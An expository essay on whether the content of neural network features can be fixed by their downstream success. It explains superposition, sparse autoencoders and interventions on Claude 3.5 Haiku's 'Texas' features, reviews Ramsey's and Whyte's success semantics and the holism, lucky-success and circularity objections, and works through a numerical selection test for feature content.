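# Assigning content to neural network features by their downstream success, and the holism objection

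## What is a feature, and what does it mean for one to have content?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what trained neural networks do by examining their internal parts. In many of these explanations, some part of a network represents something, such as a dog's snout in a photograph or the state of Texas in a sentence. Success semantics, a philosophical theory that goes back to Frank Ramsey, ties the content of a belief, or what the belief is about, to the conditions under which actions based on it succeed. Applied to networks, the theory would tie what an internal part represents to the conditions under which the rest of the network, using that part, produces the right output.

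### Directions and superposition

A neural network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each place in the list is a neuron. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a prediction of the next one. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers process it within each position. In an image classifier, early layers may act as edge detectors while later ones respond to parts of objects (Landau and Keren 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*).

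A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call it polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes an ideal classifier in which each neuron fires for only one thing, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog snout. Some real neurons come close to this, but few in language models do, so researchers turned from single neurons to directions. The activations of a layer with a thousand neurons are a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern across all the neurons. On the usual picture, the activity of a layer is a sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each w is the direction of one feature and each f measures how strongly that feature is present.

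A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another. Networks seem to use many more by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which one dimension holds two features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores a single number h, the first feature minus the second. Suppose the first marks that a text is in French and the second that it mentions a dog. French alone gives 1, a dog alone gives −1, and neither gives 0. A later step that outputs h when it is positive, and zero otherwise, detects French. The same step applied to −h detects the dog. The scheme fails only on a French text that mentions a dog, where the two features cancel and h is 0 again. If each feature appears independently in one text out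 of a hundred, this happens in one text out of ten thousand.

### Finding features and intervening on them

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to detect a property chosen in advance. For example, training a linear probe on activations from texts labelled as French or not French tests whether a direction separates the two groups. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but a bad score is weaker evidence that they lack it. In the earlier two-feature example, no linear readout recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, although the non-linear step recovers both almost perfectly.

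A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without starting from a list of properties. It is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that it learns. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once. The dictionary entries are the candidate features. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), this is now the dominant meaning of "feature", though people also use the word for single neurons, directions found by any method, and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). A related network, the transcoder, learns to imitate what an MLP layer computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic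 released in October 2024.

None of this shows that the network uses the directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes this point about toy networks whose true features are known: even when every direction the autoencoder recovers is correct, the match is a correlation. To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers change the network's internal activity and look at what happens to the output. Ablation removes a feature, typically by setting its activity to zero. Steering turns the activity along a direction up or down. Activation patching replaces an internal state with the one the network had on another input.

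Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Between the Dallas features and the output, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features that they labelled "Texas". When they suppressed that group and switched on a "California" group, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Vehicle and content

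The word "feature" has a second, more important ambiguity, because it can mean something inside the network or something in the input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both meanings within individual papers. A well-known 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues describes features as "connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but it also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", which puts them in the picture of the dog.

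Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. In the Dallas case, the vehicle is a pattern of activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which researchers can measure, suppress or replace with another. The content, if the label is right, is that the US state in question is Texas. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that using "feature" for both conflates research into what models represent with research into which parts of them do the representing. It is clearest to use "feature" only for the vehicle.

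A theory of success needs content that can be true or false, which a concept alone can't be. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the difference between concepts and propositions with a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A feature labelled "Texas" can be read as expressing a proposition because it is active on some inputs and not others. Its activity on a given input then means roughly that Texas is the state in question there, which can be true or false. The dispute is about representation in the stricter sense Chalmers uses, where an internal state must stand for something, rather than the looser sense common in machine learning, where any pattern of activity counts.

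### Why the label does not settle it

Researchers usually label a feature by running the network over a large body of text, collecting the passages on which the feature is most active, and looking for what they have in common. In the textbook cases from *DECODE* (2026), a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is labelled mathematics, and one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is labelled typos. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a language model writes the labels. To grade a label, a model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on various texts, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Lindsey and colleagues call their own short labels very rough. People chose one of them, "Texas", after viewing the passages on which the feature was most active.

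Some of the trouble with feature labels is ordinary error that better methods can reduce. Researchers usually interpret a feature in an image model by looking at the image patches where it is most active. But attention mixes information across the whole image, so the patch where a feature is active may not be the patch that caused the activity. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the causes instead. One feature that might have passed for an open-mouth detector also needed eyes and a nose, and they describe it as a "roaring face" feature. Their method is a better way to find out what drives a feature than looking at the top patches.

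Even knowing every cause of a feature's activity would not settle its content. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example. The feature could represent coffee, in which case its activation on "coffins" is an error, or it could represent words that begin with "coff", in which case the activation is correct. A complete list of the inputs that activate the feature fits both descriptions equally well.

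Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty about minds in the 1980s and called it the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren apply it to machine learning. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in bad light", so it is correct even when the person is looking at a horse, and it can never be wrong. A second problem is that the dog is only one link in a causal chain that also includes the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina, and the causal account gives no reason to say that the state represents the dog rather than another link.

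*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) uses two examples to show how loosely correlation and information determine what a state represents. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright strip beside a dark one. If correlation is enough for representation, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a scrap of texture, all at once. In the second example, a person who has just put on glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup that is on the right. The natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But their visual states carry exactly as much information about the scene as anyone else's, since the glasses only rearrange it, so an account based on information can't explain the error.

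The two-feature network has the same gap. A French text about a dog leaves h at zero, so the network seems to have missed both features. But if zero represents whatever produces it, then zero represents "neither, or both", and the network has made no error.

Landau and Keren report a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible accidental correlations between a model's activations and a given property grows with the size of the model. A larger model will therefore have more activity that matches "Texas" by luck.

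If features can never be wrong, it is empty to explain a network's error by saying that it misrepresented its input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that almost, but not quite, computes whether two shapes are the same. When the network labels a pair incorrectly, a natural explanation is that a state inside it misrepresented the two shapes as the same. To allow for such explanations, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), following the philosopher Harding, counts an activation pattern as a representation of something only if the pattern carries information about that thing, the network uses the pattern, and the pattern could misrepresent the thing.

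A standard of correctness could come from the task a system serves. Baker and colleagues discuss the example of people seeing faces in electrical outlets. If we suppose that the relevant brain area serves the task of identifying other humans, its response to an outlet counts as a mistake. This gives us a standard, but the researcher supplies the task. It would be better if the standard came from the system itself, most obviously from what the system does with a state once it has it. Landau and Keren conclude from the philosophical literature that a state's content depends on the later processes that use it as well as on whatever produced it. Success semantics is an attempt to answer whether what a network does with a feature could determine what the feature represents.

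Interventions alone do not establish what a feature's content is. Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones and getting "Sacramento" is strong evidence that the model uses the "Texas" features in naming the capital. It doesn't establish whether those features stand for the state of Texas, for the word "Texas", or for whatever state has Austin as its capital. Shi and colleagues have a useful scale of six strengths of claim about a feature. The weakest is that some decoder can find it, and the strongest is that the account predicts behaviour that nobody fitted it to. The Dallas experiment supports one of the stronger claims. But their definitions take a feature's identity as given, so the scale grades how well a feature is encoded and used and leaves open what makes it a feature for French, for example.

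### Do networks have clean features at all?

A prior doubt is whether networks divide into units that each have one clear meaning. Smith, a critic of the belief that they do, says it was for a time "extremely widespread and influential in interpretability circles". He calls it the strong feature hypothesis, or "SAE realism", after the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

Evidence against this view has accumulated. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows, a feature for mathematics may split into one for algebra and one for geometry, and there is no agreed size at which to stop. It also found absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in arbitrary cases where another feature activates instead. Absorption makes errors hard to count, because an inactive feature may be a miss or may only mean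 that another feature is representing the concept. The Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone* adds that even a sparse autoencoder with perfect reconstruction would not determine a unique set of features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes work in which meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. Perhaps the most damaging evidence comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which froze parts of the autoencoders at their random starting values and found that they stayed competitive with fully trained ones on four standard measures. A good score on those measures is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the network relies on.

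Williams and colleagues see no reason why a network should have a single correct decomposition, since biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the one true level. They may be right, and their view makes feature splitting less of a problem, but it doesn't address the random baselines. It also leaves the question of content open. The vehicle might be a neuron, a direction, a curved region of the space, or a loose cluster like the "Texas" group, which Lindsey and colleagues assembled by hand. In each case, anyone who says that it represents Texas has to explain what makes that so, and what it would mean for the vehicle to be active in error.

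## What does success semantics say about beliefs?

Frank Ramsey sketched success semantics in a single paragraph of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium on what it is to believe something. He thought truth itself was easy to explain, since "it is true that Caesar was murdered" adds only emphasis or style to "Caesar was murdered". The hard part is to explain what makes a state of someone's mind a judgement about Caesar's murder in particular. Once we can explain that, we also know when the judgement is true.

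### Ramsey's chicken

Ramsey's example is a chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar and now leaves that sort alone. We might say that the chicken believes they are poisonous. It has no words for caterpillars or poison, so its belief can't consist of words it says to itself. Avoiding the caterpillars keeps the chicken healthy if they are poisonous but just makes it miss a meal if they are harmless, so its behaviour is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. Ramsey proposed that any actions that are useful if, and only if, a condition holds could count as a belief that the condition holds.

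Ramsey put this cautiously, as a view that "might well be held", and then turned to the beliefs that people express in words or other symbols. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, reads Ramsey as explicitly claiming that the account should not extend to these verbal beliefs. But in the 1927 text, Ramsey wrote only that he preferred to discuss them, not that the account fails for them. A few pages later, he wrote that verbal beliefs are important because of their causes and especially their effects, which are "more often satisfactory" when we believe what is so.

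Ramsey also saw why human belief is more complicated than the chicken's. No single action always goes with a given human belief, and a belief may lead to action only in particular circumstances. The chicken has one response to its caterpillars and, we can assume, a constant interest in staying well. A person who believes that some berries are poisonous may avoid them or feed them to a rat, depending on what they want. A theory of human belief therefore has to include desires.

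### From the chicken to the cupboard

The philosopher Jamie Whyte added desires to the theory in a 1990 paper. His principle, as quoted by Nanay, is that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when the belief combines with any desire to cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire. This goes further than Ramsey in two ways. It covers every belief, including the verbal ones Ramsey had set aside. It also treats a belief as a state that causes actions, whereas Ramsey had been willing to call the chicken's actions themselves a belief. The second change makes the theory a candidate for assigning content to features, which are also internal states that affect what a system does.

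Nanay illustrates the principle with a boy who wants to eat a cookie and believes that the cookies are in the cupboard. He opens the cupboard and reaches inside. This will get him what he wants if there are cookies in the cupboard, which is roughly what he believes.

This is only roughly what he believes, because a single desire doesn't fix the content precisely enough. The boy would succeed in eating a cookie if just one were in the cupboard, even if all the others were in a tin on the table. His success therefore can't distinguish the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard from the belief that at least one cookie is. But suppose he wants to take all the cookies to school. The same belief leads him to empty the cupboard into his bag, and he succeeds only if all the cookies were there.

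This is why the principle covers any desire. Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel defended the theory in a 2003 book on Ramsey. Their version similarly requires the truth condition to guarantee success whatever desires motivate the action, as González de Prado Salas (2018) reports in *Still Unsuccessful*.

We can write the idea out more exactly. Defenders of the theory generally treat the content of a belief as a set of possible situations, namely those in which the belief is true. For a belief b and a desire d, let S(b, d) be the set of situations in which the action that b and d together cause would fulfil d. The truth condition of b is then the overlap of all these sets:

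T(b) = the situations that belong to S(b, d) for every desire d.

The desire to eat one cookie gives a large set of situations, including the one with a single stray cookie. The desire to take all the cookies to school excludes that situation, so T(b) does not include it.

Taking the overlap also gives the least demanding condition that guarantees success. More demanding conditions guarantee it too, but they can include things the belief is not about. If the cookies are in the cupboard and it is raining, every action the boy bases on his belief will succeed, but his belief is not about rain. Ramsey's "if, and only if" had already excluded such additional conditions. Whyte's "guarantees" excludes them only if we read it as referring to the least demanding condition that guarantees success.

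The best-known problem for success semantics is that an action can fail even when the belief behind it is true, because the person's other beliefs are false or an unforeseen obstacle gets in the way. This is the basis of the holism objection. Nanay and Simon Blackburn have each proposed versions of the theory that try to deal with it.

A smaller difficulty is that people hold many beliefs with some doubt. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, who is only 50% confident of some claim. She wants money, so she accepts a bet that pays her $500 if the claim is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her action fulfils her desire if the claim is false, so a careless use of the principle would treat her partial belief in the claim as a belief that it is false. A natural repair is to consider what Ida would do if she were certain of the claim, since she would then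 have no reason to take the bet. The content of her belief would then depend on how she would act if she were certain, but the principle already depends on how people would act if they had other desires.

### Lucky success

People sometimes get what they want by acting on a false belief. In an example from González de Prado Salas, a traveller wants to catch the four o'clock train to London but believes that it leaves at five. His watch is an hour fast, so he arrives at four and catches it. If one success were enough to make a belief true, his belief would be true. The disjunction problem would also return, because his belief would be correct if either the train leaves at five, or it leaves at four and his watch is an hour fast.

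Whyte (1997) and Dokic and Engel both answer that a false belief can lead to success in a particular action, but only a true one would lead to success in all the actions it could cause. Suppose the traveller wants a friend to see him off and tells her that the train leaves at five. Her watch is right, so she arrives an hour after he has gone. The situation with the fast watch belongs to S(b, d) when d is the desire to catch the train, but not when d is the desire to have his friend there. So it is not in T(b), and the belief correctly counts as false in that situation. The traveller's other beliefs matter as well as his desires. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, allows for this by reporting Whyte's claim as being that, for any false belief, there are some desires and some true beliefs with which it would combine to cause a failure. For example, if the traveller had also had a true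 belief about the time, he would have missed his train.

The answer works well when the luck is confined to a few actions. Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, discusses a case of Will Gamester's that shows where it could fail. Jack believes that there is water in a bucket. The bucket is empty, but a generous stranger will give him all the water he wants if he tries to get it from the bucket. Jack gets his water by acting on a false belief. As the case stands, Whyte can reply that the stranger only helps Jack get water. If Jack had wanted a heavy bucket to hold down the corner of a tent, he would have failed.

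But we can imagine a stranger who would make every action that Jack might base on this belief succeed. The belief would then be true according to the principle, although the bucket is empty. Such a stranger is far-fetched, but a principle about what guarantees success has to cover far-fetched situations too. Gamester used his case to criticise certain theories of truth, but the distinction he drew is useful here. The truth of Jack's belief explains why he gets water when the bucket is full, whereas Jack's success is a coincidence when the stranger steps in. Whyte's principle ignores this difference because it depends only on whether the action succeeds.

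Anandi Hattiangadi has a more practical objection, which Shojaeenejad also reports. Whyte's answer separates true beliefs from false ones because only true beliefs guarantee success. If true beliefs also sometimes lead to failure, the contrast is less sharp than he needs, and he would have to explain what "guarantee" means, if not success every time.

### Why the theory is attractive

Much of the theory's appeal is that it promises to explain content without assuming any, so the explanation doesn't use words such as "means", "refers" or "is about". According to Shojaeenejad, the theory needs only causal tendencies and facts about which behaviour would bring about which outcomes under which conditions. The natural sciences already deal with these kinds of fact. In this form, the theory also doesn't appeal to an agent's past, unlike theories that derive content from selection by past success.

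Success semantics also allows for error. Failing to do so was the main problem with accounts that identify a state's content with whatever causes it. Shojaeenejad gives the example of someone who sees a cat on a dark night and takes it for a dog. They want to give the animal something it will like, so they put out dog food, which would have worked if the animal had been a dog. The state's content is therefore that the animal is a dog, and the state is false. A cat in the dark is among the things that cause this state, but it isn't part of the content, because actions based on the state tend to fail when the animal is a cat.

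The theory also gives a reason to pick out the dog from the rest of the causal chain, because the success of putting out dog food depends on what the animal will eat. If the same light reached the eye from a cat, the plan would fail. Similarly, the chicken benefits from avoiding the caterpillar because the caterpillar is poisonous, not because of how it looks.

A third attraction is that the theory gives a plausible account of what animals without language represent, as González de Prado Salas notes although he rejects the theory. It is less clear how simple an animal the theory can cover. Shojaeenejad argues that a state has a determinate content only if it could combine with many different beliefs and desires, and he counts it in the theory's favour that this excludes bacteria, rocks and tree rings. By that standard, Ramsey's chicken is a doubtful case. Avoiding the caterpillars would be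 just as useful if they were merely indigestible, so if the chicken only ever avoids them, its behaviour doesn't settle whether it believes that they are poisonous or only that they are bad to eat. A creature that used the same state in more varied ways would have a belief with a more definite content.

### The circularity worry

Whyte's principle explains the content of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires, but desires have content too. The boy's desire is for a cookie because getting a cookie would fulfil it, and a theory of content has to explain why it would. The obvious explanation reverses the principle for beliefs and says that a desire is for whatever outcome the actions it causes would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. Using both principles is circular, because each explains one kind of content by relying on the other.

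One response is to accept the circle and define beliefs and desires together, by their roles in a single system. Philosophers often define interlocking states this way, but Shojaeenejad argues that the two principles contain too little information for it to work here. If we remove the words "belief", "desire", "true" and "fulfilled" from them, all that remains is that two kinds of state combine to cause behaviour, and that the behaviour gives states of the second kind one property when states of the first kind have another. This doesn't determine which kind of state is belief, or which property is truth.

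Dokic and Engel think the circularity is harmless as long as we have independent evidence of what someone believes or wants. Shojaeenejad replies that this would reduce the theory to a method for working out what people believe. He seems to be right. We may be able to discover that the boy wants a cookie by watching or asking him, but that doesn't explain what makes his state a desire for a cookie.

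Whyte's own answer, in a 1991 paper, was to identify some desires whose content doesn't depend on beliefs. He started from Bertrand Russell's idea that a desire goes away when we get what we want. This is too crude by itself, because other things can also end a desire. A glass of sour milk, for example, can end a desire for food (Chandler 2006, *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*). Whyte therefore added a second condition, that the outcome must also strengthen the tendency to do whatever led to it. Someone who is hungry late at night and finds an open restaurant is more likely to go there the next time, whereas someone who loses their appetite over sour milk won't reach for it the next time they are hungry. A basic desire, as Whyte called it, is therefore a desire for the outcome that would both end the desire and reinforce the behaviour that produced the outcome.

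As Chandler sets it out, reinforcement is supposed to give the content of the basic desires, and the success principle then gives the content of the beliefs that combine with them. Those beliefs in turn give the content of the remaining desires. Each of these is a desire for whatever the actions it causes would achieve if the beliefs were true. Whyte needs this last step because reinforcement can't account for every desire. For example, the desire to be cremated can't be reinforced by being satisfied, because the person is dead by then.

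Whyte himself saw a difficulty with the basic desires. Someone may want real cherries but be unable to tell them from imitations, which would end the desire and reinforce the behaviour just as well. He replied that only what happens under normal conditions counts. Shojaeenejad prefers to start from simpler desires, such as a desire for a certain taste, which a convincing imitation does fulfil.

Chandler's simpler objection is to the step from basic desires to beliefs. The success principle covers every desire a belief could combine with, so to work out the belief's content, we need to know the content of all those desires, not only the basic ones. A belief that combines only with basic desires can't help us work out the content of any others, and if it does combine with others, we needed to know their content before we began.

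The best repair is probably to let the basic desires alone settle the content of the first beliefs and to build upwards from there. Shojaeenejad proposes a scheme of this kind, with beliefs and desires at successive levels. This breaks the circle, but it loses some of the advantage of a principle that covers any desire. The variety of the boy's desires distinguished "the cookies are in the cupboard" from "at least one cookie is" and ruled out the lucky successes. If only hunger and a liking for sweet things count at the first level, the content of his belief may be no more definite than that there is something sweet to eat in the cupboard.

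## How does the account apply to a feature in a network?

Philosophers developed success semantics for people and animals, and a search found nobody who applies it by name to features in neural networks. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet five conditions taken from theories of representation, such as carrying information about the world and having a structure that mirrors it, but Whyte's condition is not one of the five. Williams (2025) probably comes closest in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asking whether language models succeed at their tasks because their internal states correspond to things in the world. The account below is therefore built from Whyte's principle and related work, and nobody seems to have defended it in this form.

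### From beliefs to features

Whyte's principle can cover states that aren't conscious or put into words, and Shojaeenejad (2017) gives a neural state as an example. To apply the principle to a network, we need counterparts for the belief, the action and the desire.

An active feature is the counterpart of the belief. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "Texas" features are active while it processes the prompt about Dallas and stop being active when it finishes, so their activity is like a traveller's belief about which state she is in today. The model's weights are more like her knowledge of geography. They stay the same from one prompt to the next and store what the model learned in training, presumably including the name of the Texan capital.

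A feature doesn't have to be a belief in the full sense for the account to apply. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* explains the accuracy condition as requiring that beliefs should be true and that we explain success by their truth, which is close to Ramsey's idea. But a single feature could fail the coherence condition, which concerns how beliefs fit together, and still have content, because the account requires only a condition under which the feature is correct.

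The counterpart of the action is the network's output, or any later computation that draws on the feature. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models have stable enough dispositions to count as performing actions. The account doesn't depend on the answer. The network raises the probability of "Austin" because the feature is active, and this can go well or badly whether or not we call it an action.

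The desire's counterpart in a network is harder to find. The boy's desire for a cookie helps cause him to open the cupboard, and it also determines what counts as success. In a network, these two roles are separate. The words "the capital of" in the prompt help cause the output, because they lead the model to name a capital rather than, say, a governor. But words in a prompt don't make "Austin" a success. That requires a standard, which may come from outside the network.

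The account has an advantage over the theory for people in that it avoids the circularity worry, because a standard of success is not an internal state whose content needs explaining. But the account is only as objective as its standard. If the researcher chooses the standard, the researcher has partly chosen the content, as with the brain area that responds to faces in electrical outlets.

With these substitutions, Whyte's principle applies directly to features. For a feature f and a use u, such as naming a state's capital, let S(f, u) be the set of situations in which the output f leads to in that use meets the standard. The content of f would be the overlap of these sets across all its uses. If f has only one use, its content may be as loose as that of the chicken's belief about the caterpillars. Comparing several uses is a separate task.

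### Three standards of success

Whether a state is useful depends on the task. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant when the rat is looking for food but matters when it is looking for a place to climb out. A language model's output can be judged by at least three standards, and the same output can meet one and fail another.

One kind of success is low training loss. In the first stage of training, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next, so it shrinks as that probability rises. The loss is about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1.

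Success could also mean giving a correct answer, and Williams has a good example of how this differs from low loss. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw", which still predicts what people write but is now wrong. A theory that ties content to success could therefore assign different contents to the same internal state, depending on the standard. The state might concern what people write after such a question if the standard is low loss, but it would concern Poland if the standard is a correct answer. The example leaves open which standard training sets.

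We could also judge success by whether a later component does its job. Landau and Keren's emphasis on later processes makes this standard attractive, but its usefulness depends on how we describe the job. Suppose the "Texas" feature is wrongly active on a prompt about Shreveport, which is in Louisiana, and a later component responds by raising the probability of "Austin". If the component's job is to turn "Texas" activity into "Austin", it has done its job, and it would have done so whatever city was in the prompt. Its success then depends on nothing outside the network, so we can't use it to determine what the feature represents.

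If the component's job is instead to raise the probability of the right capital, it has failed, and it failed because the feature was active in the wrong place. This description gives the feature content, and it fits Williams and colleagues' definition of content as the external condition that is relevant to the task and makes sense of how the internal states interact. Judging the component by this job, rather than by the network's final answer, has the advantage that errors later in the network don't affect the judgment. The disadvantage is that somebody has to say what the component is for, because it has no loss function of its own.

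The correct answer is the simplest of the three to score, so the example below uses it.

### Two tests

Real networks get some things wrong even when a feature is right, so we can't require that the condition guarantee success. A weaker requirement is that success should be more common when the condition holds. For a candidate condition C, the rise in success is:

rise(C) = the success rate when the feature is active and C holds, minus the success rate when the feature is active and C does not hold.

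In the contribution test, we ablate the feature and check whether success falls. In the selection test, we compare candidate conditions and take the one with the largest rise in success as the feature's content.

Williams asks two similar questions about map-like structures inside a network. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing responds to the structure. The shades of neurons might happen to match something in the world, for example, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. The second, success relevance, is whether the system succeeds because the structure matches a particular thing. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches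 flies.

Suppose a feature is active on 200 prompts that each name a city and ask for the capital of its state. The city is in Texas in 160 of them, and the network answers 144 of these correctly. The other 40 name cities elsewhere, such as Shreveport or Albuquerque, and the network answers only 4 of them correctly. If the feature's content is "Texas", the network's success rate is 0.90 when the feature is correct and 0.10 when it isn't, a rise of 0.80.

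We can compare this with a broader condition, that the city is in the American South, and a narrower one, that the city is Dallas. Suppose 20 of the 40 non-Texan cities are in the South, and 50 of the prompts name Dallas.

| Candidate condition | Right when it holds | Right when it does not | Rise in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city is in Texas | 144 of 160 (0.90) | 4 of 40 (0.10) | 0.80 |
| The city is in the American South | 146 of 180 (0.81) | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 0.71 |
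| The city is Dallas | 45 of 50 (0.90) | 103 of 150 (0.69) | 0.21 |

The selection test rejects the broader condition because it includes 20 prompts on which the network mostly fails, and the narrower one because it excludes 110 prompts on which the network mostly succeeds. So the test penalises conditions that are too demanding or not demanding enough, as Ramsey's "if, and only if" did.

The result differs from what we would get by looking only at when the feature is active. The city is in Texas on 80% of the 200 prompts and in the South on 90% of them. Someone labelling the feature from these prompts might reasonably choose "American South", since it has fewer exceptions. The selection test gives "Texas" because the network then produces answers that are right for Texas and wrong for Louisiana. The test also gives us a reason to count the feature's activity on the other 40 prompts as misrepresentation,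 which an account based on causes could not do.

For the contribution test, we ablate the feature and run the 160 Texan prompts again. Suppose the network now gets 24 right, so its success rate falls from 0.90 to 0.15. This is good evidence that the network was relying on the feature. We run the test only on prompts where the candidate condition holds because the feature seems to cause errors on the others. Ablating it there might raise success, so an average over all 200 prompts would combine its helpful and harmful effects.

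Neither test is enough alone. A second feature could be active on the same 200 prompts even though nothing later in the network uses it. Its rise in success would also be 0.80, because the answers are the same, but ablating it would change nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a related danger in work on Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers trained probes that read the state of the board from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe could have found a record of the moves in the activations, learned the rules itself, and computed the state of the board, even if the model never did.

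Conversely, a part of a network can pass the contribution test without representing anything in particular. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that his glasses and his map both enable him to find his way around Toronto, but only the map represents the streets. A network may contain activity that keeps its numbers within a workable range. Ablating that activity would ruin all the network's answers, including those about Texas, but no condition on the city would produce a large rise in success.

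### Limits of the selection test

The selection test needs a restriction on which conditions it considers. Otherwise it will always select "this is a prompt that the network will answer correctly". The network's success rate is 1 when that condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, so no other condition can do better, but knowing this doesn't help us identify what the feature represents. It seems reasonable to require that we can state each condition without mentioning how well the network does, but this requirement doesn't follow from the theory and has to be added.

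The size of the rise also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the success rate is 0.90 for every group of Texan cities and 0.10 for every group of others. If we broaden the condition to include k prompts about non-Texan cities, leaving at least one out, the rise becomes:

0.80 × 160 / (160 + k).

With k = 20 this gives 0.71, as in the table, but with k = 1 it gives 0.795, which is far too close to 0.80 to tell the conditions apart on a sample of this size. So a researcher who wants to know whether the feature represents Texas or the South needs plenty of prompts about Louisiana and Georgia. If the feature is never active on those prompts, the selection test cannot distinguish the two interpretations, and the researcher would have to switch the feature on artificially to see what the network does.

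In this use, some conditions hold on the same prompts no matter which prompts are chosen. For example, "the city is in Texas" and "the city is in the state whose capital is Austin" hold on the same 160 prompts, so they have the same rise.

### Harding's criteria

The best developed tests of representation in language models come from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Her three criteria are information, use and misrepresentation. She offers them for different theories to adopt, not as a theory of her own. She divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. She also defines a task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

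The information criterion requires that a probe can learn to read the property from the activations, including on inputs it wasn't trained on. The use criterion requires an intervention that makes the activations less informative about the property while leaving their information about other properties roughly unchanged. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives 99% of the probability to "is" and 1% to "are", and we then remove its information about whether the subject is singular. If it now gives 50% to each, it was probably using the information. If it instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its performance may be worse, but its output still distinguishes singular from plural, so we must have damaged something else.

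Looking at the network's wrong answers would improve the contribution test. In the example, ablation leaves the network wrong on 136 of the 160 Texan prompts. If the wrong answers are the capitals of other states, the network has probably lost track of which state was in question. If they aren't capitals at all, the ablation may have damaged the network's ability to name capitals, and the fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.15 is then weak evidence that the feature represents Texas.

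Harding's intervention is meant to reduce the information about a property in any form that the downstream part could plausibly read, whereas ablating one feature may leave the same information elsewhere in the layer, perhaps in features for particular cities. A feature could therefore represent Texas and yet have a small measured contribution, because the network can use the information that remains.

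On her account, an activation misrepresents a property if correcting it would improve the output. She imagines that BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would alter the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without disturbing other properties, and check whether the model gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. For the Texas feature, we could take the Shreveport prompt, replace the "Texas" activation with a "Louisiana" one, and check whether the model outputs "Baton Rouge".

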